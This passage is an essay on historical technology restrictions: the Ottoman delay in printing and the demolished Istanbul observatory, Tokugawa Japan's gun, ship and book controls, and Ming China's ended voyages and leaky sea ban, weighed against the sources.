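S₀ is the surplus the economy produces without the new technology, and β₀ is the basic share the ruler can collect. θ measures how productively people may use the technology, from 1 (not at all) to θ* (the most productive use). γ is the technology's effect on the ruler's legitimacy, and is negative if the technology undermines him. Revenue rises with θ only while 1 + γθ is positive. Suppose free printing would double the surplus, so that θ* is 2. The ruler's best policy then depends on γ.

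| γ | Change in revenue if he allows everything | His best policy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | +48% | Allow everything |
| −0.7 | −1% | Allow uses up to θ = 1.43, which raises revenue by 6% |
| −1.2 | −40% | Suppress the technology |

So a ruler may ban something that would make his country richer, because he would get a smaller share. The ruler must also pay to enforce any restriction. Here the sultans had an advantage, since officials can recognise a forbidden script at a glance, whereas to ban particular titles they would have to read the books. European kings had less to gain from a ban, because by 1450 they depended less on the Church for their legitimacy, and their printers could move to another state. (The Catholic Church censored books but did not try to abolish the press.)

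The theory also explains why the same sultans took up firearms so quickly. Guns helped their soldiers conquer land and collect taxes, so γ was positive. A general Ottoman dislike of foreign inventions, which older historians often assumed, would not explain why the sultans treated guns and printing differently.

On this account, the sultans relaxed their restriction on printing when they depended less on the religious scholars. During the seventeenth century a few families took over the top religious posts, and five of them supplied 12 of that century's 42 chief muftis. The scholars lost respect in the provinces, while local notables became more important as tax collectors and spokesmen for their towns. By the 1720s the sultan could also rely on the notables, whose support printing did not threaten.

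Coşgel and colleagues have weak evidence that there was a restriction to relax. They cite the lack of earlier Turkish printing, which is what needs explaining. They also cite the wording of the 1727 decree, in which the sultan hoped that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again. But Müteferrika had reasons to want a decree even if printing was already legal. He was asking for money, and he could expect trouble from copyists and some of the clergy. Müteferrika also printed the decree in his first book, which led Schwartz to think that he used it to promote his press.

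If no decree existed before 1727, there was no 242-year ban to explain. The argument about incentives could still explain why a sultan would turn down petitions or decline to pay for a press, and why a Muslim with some capital might not bother to ask for permission. The account of how the restriction ended is also somewhat weak. Ahmed III waited for the chief mufti's opinion before he signed, and he put religious scholars in charge of the proofs, so he still cared a good deal about their approval. The rise of the notables may have made a licence possible, but it doesn't explain why one came in 1727. An embassy to France in 1720–21 explains the date better, since one of its members, Said Efendi, financed Müteferrika after returning home.

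### Scribes, type and readers

Older accounts put much of the blame on the copyists. The often-repeated claim that Istanbul had 80,000 or more of them comes from Marsigli. Ayalon points out that the city had perhaps 200,000 to 250,000 adult men, so about one in three would have had to earn his living from books. It is also unclear whether the copyists had a guild that could press the government. The scribes of Paris had one, but according to Coşgel and colleagues they delayed printing there by only 20 years.

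Cost probably hindered Ottoman printing more than the difficulty of making Arabic type. The type was harder to make than Latin type because Arabic letters join and change shape within a word, but European printers had been using it since the early sixteenth century, and some of their books reached Ottoman libraries. A printer had to pay for type, presses and hundreds of copies before he sold one, while a copyist needed only pens and paper. Müteferrika needed a rich partner and still asked the state for help, and his heirs were left with more than 2,500 unsold books.

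Weak demand best explains the slow start after 1727, but this explanation has a problem too. Historians often put Ottoman literacy at 2–3% around 1800, against 10–30% in western Europe in the sixteenth century. These are rough guesses, and printing itself may have caused part of the gap. Ayalon stresses that most Europeans were also poor and unable to read when Gutenberg began, yet their printers produced some 30,000 titles by 1500. He suggests that the difference lay in how Muslims used texts. They learned, testified and recited poetry aloud, and manuscripts met the needs of those who read. He admits that he has to infer this, because Ottoman writers before the eighteenth century hardly mentioned printing.

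Historians have also changed their minds about the religious scholars. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, finds them running the presses they had supposedly opposed. Senior judges revived Müteferrika's press at intervals between 1747 and 1755. A professor from a religious college was the first director of the Imperial Press, which the government founded in 1797 because it urgently needed textbooks. Calligraphers found work there too, since readers wanted printed books to look like manuscripts. Most of this evidence comes from after 1727, when printing already had the sultan's approval, so it can't show what scholars thought in 1500. The religious scholars also did not all agree. Ayalon cites the historian Guy Burak, who argues that the established religious hierarchy objected to Müteferrika's plan.

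### The observatory that Murad III demolished

The destruction of an observatory in Istanbul is a much clearer case of Ottoman suppression. Murad III, the sultan who later protected the Italian book merchants, paid for the observatory in the 1570s. The astronomer Taqi al-Din ran it and planned to use its large instruments to correct the old tables of planetary positions. Murad had the building torn down in January 1580.

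His motives are less certain. The Ottoman biographer Atai, writing in the following century, blamed the chief mufti, who supposedly warned the sultan that prying into the heavens brought misfortune and that states which built observatories soon came to ruin. The warning may have been persuasive because Taqi al-Din had predicted good fortune for the sultan when a great comet appeared in 1577, but plague followed. Court politics may also have played a part, because the grand vizier Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, who had backed the project, was assassinated in October 1579.

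Murad did not need much infrastructural power for this. The observatory was a single building in his own capital, he was paying for it, and nobody could have hidden its instruments or easily afforded to replace them. He did not forbid all astronomy, since court astronomers went on preparing calendars and horoscopes. Yet Istanbul had no comparable state observatory until 1868. Fear of another demolition may have discouraged astronomers from proposing one, but they also had few other patrons to turn to. Tycho Brahe was making similar observations in Denmark at the time with the king's support. When a later king withdrew that support in the 1590s, Brahe took his instruments abroad and found a new patron in Prague.

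## Firearms and foreign books in Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa shogunate restricted firearms, along with large ships, some foreign books and new kinds of goods, but it left a great many guns in the villages. Most English-language accounts of the Japanese gun ban go back to *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), a short book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Historians of Japan reject much of Perrin's account, in which Japan made and used firearms on a huge scale in the sixteenth century, then returned to the sword and did almost without guns for more than 200 years.

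### Perrin's account and its appeal

By the traditional account, Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns, in which a smouldering cord lights the powder, to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japanese smiths were copying them within two years. In *A Giant Step Back*, a review of Perrin's book, the historian Watt (1979) repeats the book's figures of 10,000 gunners on one side in a battle of 1575 and 40,000 in the army that invaded Korea some twenty years later.

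Perrin dated the retreat from guns to 1603. He argued that samurai who had spent years mastering the sword hated a weapon that peasants could learn quickly, so the new government made gun-making a monopoly and allowed very little of it. This lasted until an American squadron arrived in 1853. Kirkus Reviews (1979) noted that guns were "in effect abolished" without "ever being officially proscribed", so even on this account the gun ban that Kelly lists among his long prohibitions would have held in practice without ever being law.

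According to the Nippon Foundation, Perrin came to the subject as a soldier in the Korean War, when he learned that a Japanese army with guns had reached the same stretch of the Chinese border centuries earlier. But he wrote the book with nuclear weapons in mind. In an afterword, he argued that Japan disproved the common belief that people will inevitably go on making anything they know how to make. A review in the magazine Rain likened the book to David's slingshot, aimed at the threat of nuclear war, but also quoted Perrin's admission that Japan was "no exact analogy". The blogger lupusyonderboy writes in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* that the comparison is tempting because Japan under the shoguns was nearly a closed system, so disarming its warring houses looks a little like disarming all the powers on Earth.

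Watt doubted that an unusual case from a closed feudal country in a long peace could prove so much. The comparison is also weak because Japan's warring houses were ruled by a shogun who had beaten his rivals in battle, while nobody has that kind of authority over the nuclear powers.

Both sides of the American gun-control debate also later used this story. Enomoto (2018) describes in *Giving Up the Gun* how supporters of gun control cite Japan as a success, while the gun-rights writer David Kopel accepts the same history and calls it the work of a dictatorship. Neither side had much reason to check whether the Japanese had given up their guns.

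### How many guns the villagers had

Japanese historians have argued against Perrin since the 1980s, and Enomoto collects their figures. The lord of Kumamoto, in the south-west, surveyed major parts of his domain and found that villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, also in the south-west, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, nearly one for every two households. In 1836, households there owned 586 guns. Villagers often had more guns than the warriors who governed them. In Matsumoto in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200.

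The strongest evidence comes from the rising of 1637–38 in Shimabara and Amakusa, in which some 14,000 villagers fought a government force of about 120,000. Afterwards the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the few surviving rebels in his territory. The shogunate replaced him for failing to prevent the revolt, and in 1639 his successor gave the guns back. If the shogunate had wanted to disarm the peasantry, it would hardly have let its own appointee rearm people who had just rebelled.

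Perrin's view has some support from the American naval officer John Rodgers, who visited Tanegashima in 1855 and thought the islanders scarcely knew how to use firearms. But Rodgers visited only one island, and only briefly, so his impression is weaker evidence than the gun counts in the surveys.

Howell (2009) explains in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* that villagers used guns to frighten or kill the deer and boar that ate their crops, and that for most of the period they regarded a gun as a farm tool. The estimate for the whole country is 150,000 to 200,000 guns at any one time, or about one for every 150 to 200 people. Howell warns that this estimate is based on the number of samurai, so the true figure could be far higher.

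Officials took guns away from villagers. The surveys that Galindo García (2026) reports in *Tools and regalia* also record how many they took.

| Domain | Guns villagers kept | Guns confiscated | Share confiscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto | 540 | 500 | 48% |
| Owari | 2,780 | 3,080 | 53% |
| Kishū | 6,994 | 8,013 | 53% |

The Matsumoto total of 1,040 matches Enomoto's figure for 1687, so the surveys probably come from the nationwide drive against unregistered guns under the fifth shogun, Tsunayoshi. The count is therefore evidence both that Matsumoto's villages were full of guns and that officials removed nearly half of them. But for the island domain of Tsushima, Galindo García lists 883 guns, all of them hunters', and no confiscations.

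### What the rules controlled

Popular accounts of Japan's gun ban often begin with the "sword hunt" of 1588, when Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who unified Japan before the Tokugawa took power, ordered villagers to give up swords, spears, bows and guns. Enomoto points out that the order's second article mentions only swords and short swords, and officials seem to have followed that article. A report from Kaga province lists 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns.

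Hideyoshi mainly wanted to separate warriors from everyone else, and the Tokugawa rules on carrying weapons in public had the same purpose. These rules concerned swords far more than guns and varied by domain. In 1633 the lord of Kumamoto penalised villagers who went out without a short sword.

The rules on using weapons were much harsher. Before unification, villages had fought one another over land and water. In 1610 the shogunate forbade villagers to use bows, spears or guns in such disputes and threatened to kill everyone in a village that disobeyed. Enomoto cites records of villages that had hundreds of weapons but kept the peace with their neighbours because they feared the government's response. They also had less need to fight, since lords now dealt with bandits and judged quarrels. Protesters who took guns to demonstrations fired them as signals, and lords generally did not fire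 on protesters.

This ban on private violence comes much closer to a successful imposed ban than anything in Perrin's book. The written order survives, and people clearly had wanted to do what it forbade and had the means to do it. Villagers rarely shot at other people from the end of the rising in 1638 until the 1840s, when, according to Howell, they began using farm guns as weapons again because they feared gangs and masterless samurai. The ban therefore held for about 200 years, though partly because courts and policing improved.

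Registration came later and in stages. Rules of 1657 for the Kantō, the region around Edo, recognised hunting and protecting crops as the main reasons for a villager to have a gun. In 1661 the shogunate told lords and magistrates there to license hunters and confiscate other guns. It repeated the instruction in 1675, which suggests that many lords and magistrates had ignored it. In 1687 it appointed a commissioner to find unregistered guns.

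Hunters usually owned their guns, but a farmer's gun nominally belonged to his lord, who lent it to him under a licence written on a wooden tag. The farmer's neighbours decided whether he could keep it. In one case Enomoto describes, a man asked to use his gun for another year, but the village judged him selfish and gave it to someone more trustworthy. The shogun's officials could not have made such judgements about thousands of strangers, but the villagers knew one another and would also hear any shot.

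The shogunate watched gunsmiths more closely. In 1607 it made Nagahama, near Kyoto, the only authorised centre for making guns and powder, and told the smiths there not to share their methods and not to sell without informing Edo. It later paid them a stipend whether they made guns or not, so that poverty would not drive them to sell in secret. At 53 checkpoints on the five great roads to Edo, guards looked for guns entering the city and women leaving it, because a lord who planned a revolt might first smuggle his wife out and weapons in.

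Villagers who found the official process too slow evaded these controls by buying "hidden guns" from clandestine makers and dealers. Howell reports that when the shogunate searched for these guns in the late 1830s, its inspectors found some in 498 Kantō villages. In the village of Sanbagawa, local officials counted 94 guns of all kinds a week before the inspection, then recounted and found six more. The government mostly registered hidden guns and promised not to punish the owners.

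### Why output fell and design stood still

Perrin's account is better supported on whether smiths made more or better guns than on whether villagers had them. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT), says that Japanese smiths did not develop flintlocks, percussion caps or breech-loading cartridges, and that the matchlock remained the only type of handheld firearm until 1854.

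The historian Alexander Astroth agrees with him about the cause. In a passage that lupusyonderboy quotes, Astroth argues that the shogunate deliberately ended gun-making and innovation in the seventeenth century so that the lords couldn't get guns at home or from abroad. Once the lords couldn't get them, the shogunate had little need of new guns itself. Other historians think peace was enough to cause the decline. Peter Lorge writes that peace made Japan's gunpowder revolution irrelevant, and Conrad Totman writes that guns "went out of style because war ended".

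Peace alone did not end the demand for guns, judging by Galindo García's figures for Sakai, a port near Osaka that went on making guns despite Nagahama's privilege. If it had, gunsmiths should have lost their business soon after 1615, when the Tokugawa defeated their last great rivals at Osaka, or at the latest after 1638. Sakai's smiths could make about 290 guns a year in the 1620s, but output seems to have peaked at 3,883 in 1653 and was still about 2,500 a year in the 1660s. By around 1700 it had fallen to about 500 a year, though Galindo García also gives a figure below 50, and both can't be right. The steepest drops followed the Kantō rules of 1657 and Tsunayoshi's extension of such rules to the whole country.

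This timing supports Astroth's view that government policy reduced output, but fits his emphasis on manufacture less well. The shogunate had restricted gun-making since 1607, yet output rose more than tenfold. It fell when officials limited who could have a gun. Part of the fall may have had nothing to do with policy, because a good matchlock lasts for generations and many buyers may already have had one. The famous gun-making towns also lost business to local smiths. Smiths in Kunitomo, the gunsmiths' village at Nagahama, could not take private orders until 1731, and smiths in Sakai could not until 1746, so the output of these two places understates national production.

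The surviving figures for Kunitomo are hard to use because sources interpret them differently. According to lupusyonderboy, the government's standing order in 1673 was for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next, or about 190 a year on average. Galindo García treats the same numbers as totals for 1625 to 1673, which would be about eight a year. The higher figure is more plausible because Kunitomo had 44 gunsmith families. This disagreement needs to be resolved before anyone can conclude that Japan almost stopped making guns.

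Better evidence, especially smiths' order books and the replies from Edo, could settle the dispute. It would show whether gun output fell because officials kept refusing lords' requests or because lords stopped ordering guns in peacetime. Prices also help, since guns should become cheaper if demand falls and more expensive if supply is restricted. Astroth finds that they became more expensive, which supports his view that policy cut output, although weak demand could also raise prices because a smith who sells only a few guns must charge more for each one. Secret production also points to unmet demand. According to MLIT, the lord of Sendai, in the north, secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade, then set up a gun works that produced guns until the nineteenth century.

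The same gun works is evidence against Astroth on design. Sendai's smiths worked in secret for a lord who would have gained from having a better weapon than his rivals, yet if MLIT is right that Japan had only matchlocks, they made no new type either. Ignorance doesn't explain this, because the Japanese had known of flintlocks since 1643, and in 1721 a Dutch captain gave one to the eighth shogun, Yoshimune. Samurai Archives, a wiki on Japanese history, says that smiths occasionally made flintlocks, and that shooters may have preferred matchlocks because they had less recoil. Smiths also kept improving the matchlock, with lighter barrels and screws in the lock.

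Contempt for guns is no better an explanation. In *Displaying Authority*, Lauro (2012) shows that the warrior elite carried guns in processions and at weddings and funerals, and that marksmanship became a samurai martial art. Eight gunnery schools produced 72 scrolls on the subject between 1608 and 1621 alone.

Lauro attributes the decline to peace, restrictions and limited foreign contact, and MLIT's *Guns as Status Symbols* also names peace and restrictions. Restrictions seem to have had a considerable effect on the number of guns, but peace probably mattered more for their design, because farmers had no use for a faster-firing gun and no army risked losing a battle by keeping old ones. An official refusal of a petition to make a new type of gun would be good evidence that restrictions held back design.

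### Ships, books and new goods

The shogunate also restricted the size of ships. In 1635 it banned those that could carry more than 500 *koku* of rice, or about 75 tonnes. The shogunate was targeting lords' warships, and in 1638 it exempted merchant ships, which later grew to twice that size and more. The ban therefore applied to coastal merchants for only three years, though it stayed in law for 218, until 1853.

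In 1630 the shogunate forbade the import of 32 titles as part of its campaign against Christianity, which it had already outlawed. Jesuit missionaries in China had written religious tracts in Chinese, and with Chinese scholars they had also produced works on astronomy, surveying and mathematics. Educated Japanese could read all of these. The ban included Matteo Ricci's translation of Euclid's geometry because Jesuits had also written about Christianity, not because the censors objected to geometry. After inspectors at Nagasaki found a Jesuit book in a Chinese ship's cargo in 1685, they became stricter and could reject a book for a passing mention of Christianity.

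The ban did not stop Japanese mathematics. Seki Takakazu worked out determinants, a tool for solving systems of equations, by 1683, about the same time as Leibniz in Germany. The ban hurt astronomy more, because European methods could improve the official calendar. The shogun Yoshimune wanted a better calendar, and the mathematician Nakane Genkei reportedly told him that the ban stood in the way. In 1720, after 90 years, Yoshimune lifted the ban on Chinese books about Western science because he needed what was in them, but books that taught Christianity stayed forbidden.

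In 1721, only a year later, Yoshimune's government forbade craftsmen and merchants to devise new goods. The order covered clothes, tools, books and even sweets, and anyone with a real need for something new had to ask permission. It was part of an austerity campaign, like the sumptuary edicts that townspeople called "three-day laws" because they were so soon ignored. People seem to have ignored this order too. By 1765 publishers in Edo were openly selling full-colour woodblock prints, a new and very popular product.

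Yoshimune opened the country to foreign astronomy but told confectioners to stick to the old recipes, and he had a practical reason for each decision. This makes it hard to describe the shogunate as hostile to novelty in general.

### Dutch learning

The Dutch were the only Europeans who could still trade with Japan, so Japanese scholars called the study of Western science *rangaku*, or Dutch learning. It began with the hereditary interpreters at Nagasaki, whom the shogunate needed for trade. Around 1740 Yoshimune told two scholars in Edo to learn Dutch as well.

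In 1771 the physician Sugita Genpaku and some colleagues watched the dissection of an executed criminal in Edo. They had brought a Dutch edition of a German anatomy book, and found that its plates matched the body while the traditional charts did not. They knew very little Dutch and had no proper dictionary, but they translated the book in about three years and published it in 1774. Sugita recalled in his memoirs how nervous they had been. The authorities had suppressed a book in 1765, apparently because it printed the Dutch alphabet. So the translators issued a short sample in 1773 to test the reaction, and later presented copies of the full book to the shogun's household. Nobody punished them. It is impossible to know how many others gave up similar projects out of the same fear, because those projects never became books.

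The field then grew for eighty years under a government that both used and distrusted it. In 1811 the shogunate set up a translation office in its astronomical bureau. The bureau's head, Takahashi Kageyasu, died in prison in 1829 after he gave maps of Japan to Philipp Franz von Siebold, a German physician at the Dutch trading post. In 1839 the government arrested the scholars Watanabe Kazan and Takano Chōei, who had criticised its policy of driving off foreign ships. It punished these men for passing on secrets or questioning policy, and others could go on reading Dutch. It came closer to banning a science with a rule, in force from 1849 to 1858, that restricted its own physicians to Chinese medicine except for surgery and eye diseases.

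Some of the new work came from the gunsmiths. Kunitomo Tōbei, from one of the families the shogunate had paid to stay at Kunitomo, copied a Dutch air gun around 1819. In the 1830s he built reflecting telescopes and used one to draw sunspots. The shogunate had kept his family's skills alive for its own arsenals, but it could not control everything he did with them.

### The closed border and its end

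Between 1633 and 1639 the shogunate issued the orders that people later called the closed-country policy, a phrase an interpreter coined in 1801 while translating a European essay. The orders barred Japanese people from leaving the country or returning from abroad, on pain of death. The shogunate also expelled the Portuguese, and when they sent an embassy from Macao in 1640 to ask to resume trade, it executed 61 members of the embassy. From 1641 the Dutch lived on Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. Chinese merchants also traded at Nagasaki, and three domains handled trade with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu people of the north.

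The closed border made restrictions on books much easier to enforce. Most foreign books arrived at Nagasaki, where a few inspectors who read Chinese could go through each cargo. No student could bring forbidden ideas home from Macao or Amsterdam. The closed border also helped control guns, mainly by limiting what the lords could buy. Lords in the south-west had grown rich on foreign trade before the 1630s, and without it they had less money for weapons and no legal way to buy them abroad.

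Despite the border controls, the Dutch could still have supplied modern guns from Dejima at almost any time, and they gave some away as presents. But Japan had no foreign enemy to use them against. The shogunate could take little credit for that, since neither Korea nor China tried to invade and the European powers were busy elsewhere. This partly supports Diamond's view that Japan could neglect guns because no neighbour threatened it. But he also says that Japan had nobody to get guns back from, although the Dutch were in Nagasaki harbour for more than 200 years.

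The need for better weapons became clear before the Americans came. In 1808 a British warship entered Nagasaki harbour and forced officials to supply it, and in 1842 news arrived that Britain had defeated China. Takashima Shūhan, a Nagasaki official, bought Dutch muskets and mortars and drilled about a hundred men with them near Edo in 1841, so MLIT's date of 1854 for the end of the matchlock's monopoly is slightly late. The shogunate bought some of his guns, but his enemies in the government had him arrested in 1842. Lords had more freedom to experiment. In 1850 the domain of Saga, which helped to guard Nagasaki, followed instructions in a Dutch book to build a furnace for casting iron cannon.

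Commodore Matthew Perry anchored near Edo with four American warships on 8 July 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate freed Takashima and, within months, repealed the ban on large ships. It also urged the lords to arm themselves, after 250 years of trying to limit their weapons. According to lupusyonderboy, who draws on Astroth, the shogunate had little choice because it was short of money and the gunsmiths it controlled could not equip a modern army. In 1854 it signed a treaty that opened two ports to American ships.

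Within about ten years, lords were importing modern rifles. The government needed strong lords to defend the coast, but those lords could also turn on it. Howell (2024), in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, calls the war that accompanied the shogunate's collapse Japan's first large-scale conflict in two centuries. The domains of Satsuma and Chōshū led the winning side in 1868 with troops who carried foreign rifles.

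## Ming China's ocean voyages and its ban on private sea trade

The single-ruler view relies on Ming China as much as on Japan, but the Chinese case involved three decisions that different people made for different reasons. The usual story, in which China sent enormous fleets as far as Africa and then abandoned the sea, merges them. San José State University's *The Chinese Treasure Fleets*, for example, says that China destroyed its fleet because of internal problems and "settled into isolation".

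| Decision | When | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on private overseas trade and travel | From 1371, relaxed in 1567 | Everyone on the coast |
| End of the state expeditions under Zheng He | Suspended in 1424, final after 1433 | The court's own fleet |
| Limits on large ships | Mostly between the 1430s and 1525 | The navy at first, and later private shipbuilders |

The sea ban began 34 years before the first fleet sailed in 1405, so it can't have started as a retreat from the voyages. The emperor who sent the fleets also enforced the ban strictly, partly because it kept private merchants from competing with him. Kelly's figure of three centuries for a ban on exploration ships doesn't match any of the three decisions.

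### Why the court stopped the voyages

Zheng He, a Muslim and a palace eunuch, led seven expeditions into the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433, with crews of close to 30,000. The Ming official histories record orders for well over a thousand ocean-going ships, according to The China Project's *The last voyage of famed Chinese admiral Zheng He*. The fleets followed routes that merchants already knew. They sailed mainly to display Chinese power and bring foreign envoys to court, though they also traded on the emperor's behalf.

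The Yongle emperor, who began the voyages, had other expensive projects. He built a new capital at Beijing, rebuilt the Grand Canal to supply it, led five campaigns against the Mongols and annexed northern Vietnam. His government printed paper money to pay its debts, which caused severe inflation. The voyages took a fairly small share of the budget and may have made a profit.

Siu (2022), in *Maritime Exclusion Policy in Ming China and Chosŏn Korea, 1368-1450*, therefore puts more weight on a struggle over revenue between the emperors and their officials. The officials had to fund the fleets out of taxes, but when the ships returned, eunuchs who answered to the emperor put the goods into storehouses they controlled. A textbook from Macmillan gives the simpler explanation that officials complained about high costs and modest returns. Both accounts may be right, since a voyage could enrich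 the palace and still lose money for the ministry that paid for it.

The officials got their first chance in 1421, when lightning burned down three new palace halls. Yongle took the fire as a warning from Heaven and asked for criticism. He received plenty and suspended the voyages, but he also imprisoned some of the critics. Early in 1424 he ordered Zheng He to sail again, but the emperor died that summer. His son, who owed the throne largely to the officials, cancelled the voyages in his first decree. The next emperor, Xuande, revived them in 1430, just after the death of the finance minister who had opposed them for years.

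Xuande died in 1435 and left the throne to an eight-year-old. The officials who governed for the boy abolished the post of commander of sea-going ships, disbanded its troops, and had the ships broken up or rebuilt as boats that could not cross deep water. They also stopped most government purchases of silk and porcelain, and in 1436 they gave the emperor a separate income so he could no longer draw freely on the treasury. In 1449 the Mongols captured him in battle. After that, anyone who proposed a voyage had to explain why the money should not go to the northern frontier.

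The court could stop the voyages without policing anyone, because no merchant could have paid for a fleet with 30,000 men, and none would have wanted one when he could trade with a few ships and no army. Several later emperors and their eunuchs tried to send out new fleets, but officials blocked them each time, which was almost the reverse of a ruler imposing a ban on his subjects.

### The missing records and the big ships

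The well-known story that officials destroyed the records of the voyages so that nobody could repeat them comes from late and conflicting sources. In the story, the Chenghua emperor asks the Ministry of War for Zheng He's papers in the 1470s. Liu Daxia, an official there, hides them and tells his minister that the voyages wasted money and lives. The best-known version comes from a book Yan Congjian wrote in 1574, about a century after the event, and a later writer has Liu burn the papers. In the official history of the dynasty, Liu instead hides the records of Yongle's war in Vietnam, to keep a eunuch from starting another war there. Liu may have hidden both sets of papers, or someone may have confused one with the other.

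The detailed logs are missing, but accident and neglect could also explain their loss. Much else survived, so if officials tried to erase what China knew about the Indian Ocean, they largely failed. Ma Huan, an interpreter on the voyages, wrote a book about the countries he saw. Zheng He and his companions set up stone inscriptions that list their expeditions, and a military handbook of the 1620s contains a chart of the route.

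The evidence that China lost the skill to build large ships is also mixed. According to the Macmillan textbook, the remaining ships with three or more masts were broken up for timber after 1474. A regulation that historians usually date to 1500 set the death penalty for private individuals who built large ships with two or more masts and used them to take forbidden goods abroad. Popular accounts often leave out the forbidden goods and describe a death penalty for shipbuilding alone. In 1525 the court ordered officials in Zhejiang and Fujian to seize any two-masted sea-going ship, whatever it carried.

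Shipwrights could still build large vessels when the government ordered them. In 1439 the court supplied new sea-going ships to envoys from Bengal and the Ryukyu Islands. In 1534 the envoy Chen Kan sailed from Fujian to the Ryukyus in a ship that, by his own account, had five masts and was about 45 metres long. This was sixty years after the court had supposedly got rid of every ship with more than two masts.

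How much skill China lost depends on how big Zheng He's ships were. San José State University gives the largest a length of 400 feet (about 120 metres), but many naval historians doubt that a wooden ship of that size could have survived the open sea. If the largest ships were half as long, shipwrights in Fujian a century later were nearly as skilled as those who built them. China did lose the state shipyards' steady orders and the crews experienced in long voyages with large fleets. Both would have disappeared once the court stopped paying for them, whether or not it restricted private builders.

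### How the sea ban leaked

Unlike the end of the voyages, the sea ban had to be enforced. In December 1371 the Hongwu emperor, who founded the dynasty, proclaimed that "not a single plank is allowed out to sea", as quoted in *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* (2019). Foreign goods could enter legally only with tribute missions, in which foreign rulers sent gifts to the emperor and received gifts and trading rights in return. A later decree ordered officials to collect weapons that people might use for piracy. It threatened offenders with the most extreme punishment and their dependants with military service on the frontier.

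Historians have usually attributed the ban to the need for defence against pirates or to a Confucian dislike of commerce. Siu argues that the court also wanted revenue. As the only legal trader, it could buy Chinese goods cheaply, keep export prices high by limiting supply, and control the distribution within China of imported pepper and sappanwood (a red dyewood). The court also hoped to keep precious metals and the secrets of gunpowder in China, and to bring coastal people under its authority.

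If revenue was an important motive, the court had less reason to enforce the ban once it gave up its own voyages. The timing of two decisions on fishing fits this. In 1431 officials in Zhejiang asked permission for coastal people to fish, and Xuande, who had just sent out the last of the great fleets, refused. In 1437, with the fleets gone, the court approved a similar request from the region around Nanjing. Fishing gave smugglers an excuse to be at sea, and in these years the court began to uncover smuggling gangs.

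Piracy grew along with the smuggling. In late 1449 a rebel named Huang Xiaoyang besieged the port of Guangzhou with more than 300 ships. The court renewed the ban that year and again in 1459 and 1460. Yet it allowed coastal shipping in Fujian from 1452 and in Zhejiang from 1472. This made the ban much harder to enforce, because a patrol that stopped a boat full of silk near the coast could not easily tell whether it was bound for the next province or for Siam.

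Many officials did not want to uncover illegal trade. Coastal families depended on it, and local governments wanted the business it brought. Most of the smuggling cases that the court recorded between 1368 and 1529 involved local officials or military officers, who were supposed to enforce the ban. This share may be too high, since the court was more likely to record an officer's crimes than a fisherman's. When the Korean official Ch'oe Pu was shipwrecked in China in 1488, he learned that merchants regularly sailed abroad and sold foreign goods in public.

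The ban was law for 196 years, from 1371 to 1567, but how long it was effective is harder to judge. If the smuggling of the late 1430s marks the end, it held for about 65 years. Some historians think overseas trade remained weak until the 1520s, which would give about 150 years. Nobody has reliable figures for how many ships sailed illegally, so the choice depends on how much trade a historian considers rare. Even if the longer estimate is right, weak demand may have done more than enforcement to limit trade in the last decades before the 1520s.

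### Piracy and the legal port of 1567

Demand rose sharply in the 1520s. China was using silver as money but mined little of it, while Japan's mines were producing more and more. Chinese merchants could make large profits by carrying silk to Japan and silver back. Portuguese traders, who had reached the South China Sea by 1513, joined in. The Jiajing emperor closed the whole coast in 1525, but according to *The Golden Age of the Wakō*, merchants could keep trading if they cooperated with the coastal patrols.

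In 1547 the court sent Zhu Wan, an unusually strict official, to enforce the ban in Zhejiang and Fujian. The next year his forces destroyed Shuangyu, a smugglers' port on an island near Ningbo. In 1549 he executed 96 captured smugglers without waiting for approval from Beijing. Officials with ties to the coastal trade had him dismissed, and he killed himself. His career suggests that the government could find the smugglers when it wanted to, but that the officials who profited from them could make enforcing the ban very dangerous.

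Ming officials began enforcing the ban more strictly again in the 1550s, and some merchants turned to piracy. The best known was Wang Zhi, whose family had traded in salt. After the ban ruined his business, he built up a pirate organisation that was rumoured to have 100,000 men. He worked from western Japan, where Ming officials could not arrest him and local lords wanted his trade and Portuguese guns. The Chinese government called such men *wokou*, or Japanese pirates, though many were Chinese.

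The pattern of attacks suggests that enforcement made piracy worse. When officials enforced the ban, the rise in pirate attacks was 1.3 times greater in coastal prefectures better suited to silk production, where merchants had more trade to lose. Pirates may also have preferred these prefectures for their wealth, but the prefectures had been rich before the crackdown too.

Ming campaigns between 1548 and 1557 removed many of the pirate leaders but did not stop the smuggling. In 1567 the court legalised private overseas trade through Yuegang, a harbour in Fujian full of smugglers. The government created a new county around the harbour and made it the empire's only legal gateway for this trade, according to the podcast The Context. Merchants needed licences, paid taxes and still could not legally sail to Japan.

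*Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* links the partial lifting of the ban to the death of the Jiajing emperor, while other historians see it as a surrender to the demands of coastal people. Lim (2013), in *From Haijin to Kaihai*, argues instead that it grew out of the Jiajing court's own gradual search for a way to end the piracy. The new policy opened only one port and excluded Japan, the most profitable destination. This supports Lim, since a court that had simply given in would probably have opened more ports and would have had little reason to exclude Japan. Still, the court sought a compromise because it had failed to end the trade by force. A legal port at least allowed it to tax some of the merchants and distinguish those with licences from those without.

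### How the Qing emptied the coast

A century later the Manchu rulers of the Qing dynasty enforced a sea ban more brutally. They had taken Beijing in 1644 but still faced the Zheng family, whose fleets supported the fallen Ming and who took Taiwan in 1662. The Zhengs depended on goods and money from the mainland, so in 1661 the Qing ordered people along much of the south-eastern coast to move inland, in many places by 15 to 25 kilometres. Soldiers burned houses and boats and killed people who went back.

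Once the Qing had evacuated the coast, their soldiers could treat anyone on the shore as an offender and did not have to tell smugglers from fishermen, which Ming patrols had failed to do. But a great many people died because of the policy, and the state lost the taxes of a rich region. Smuggling continued, because the Zhengs could bribe the guards on the boundary.

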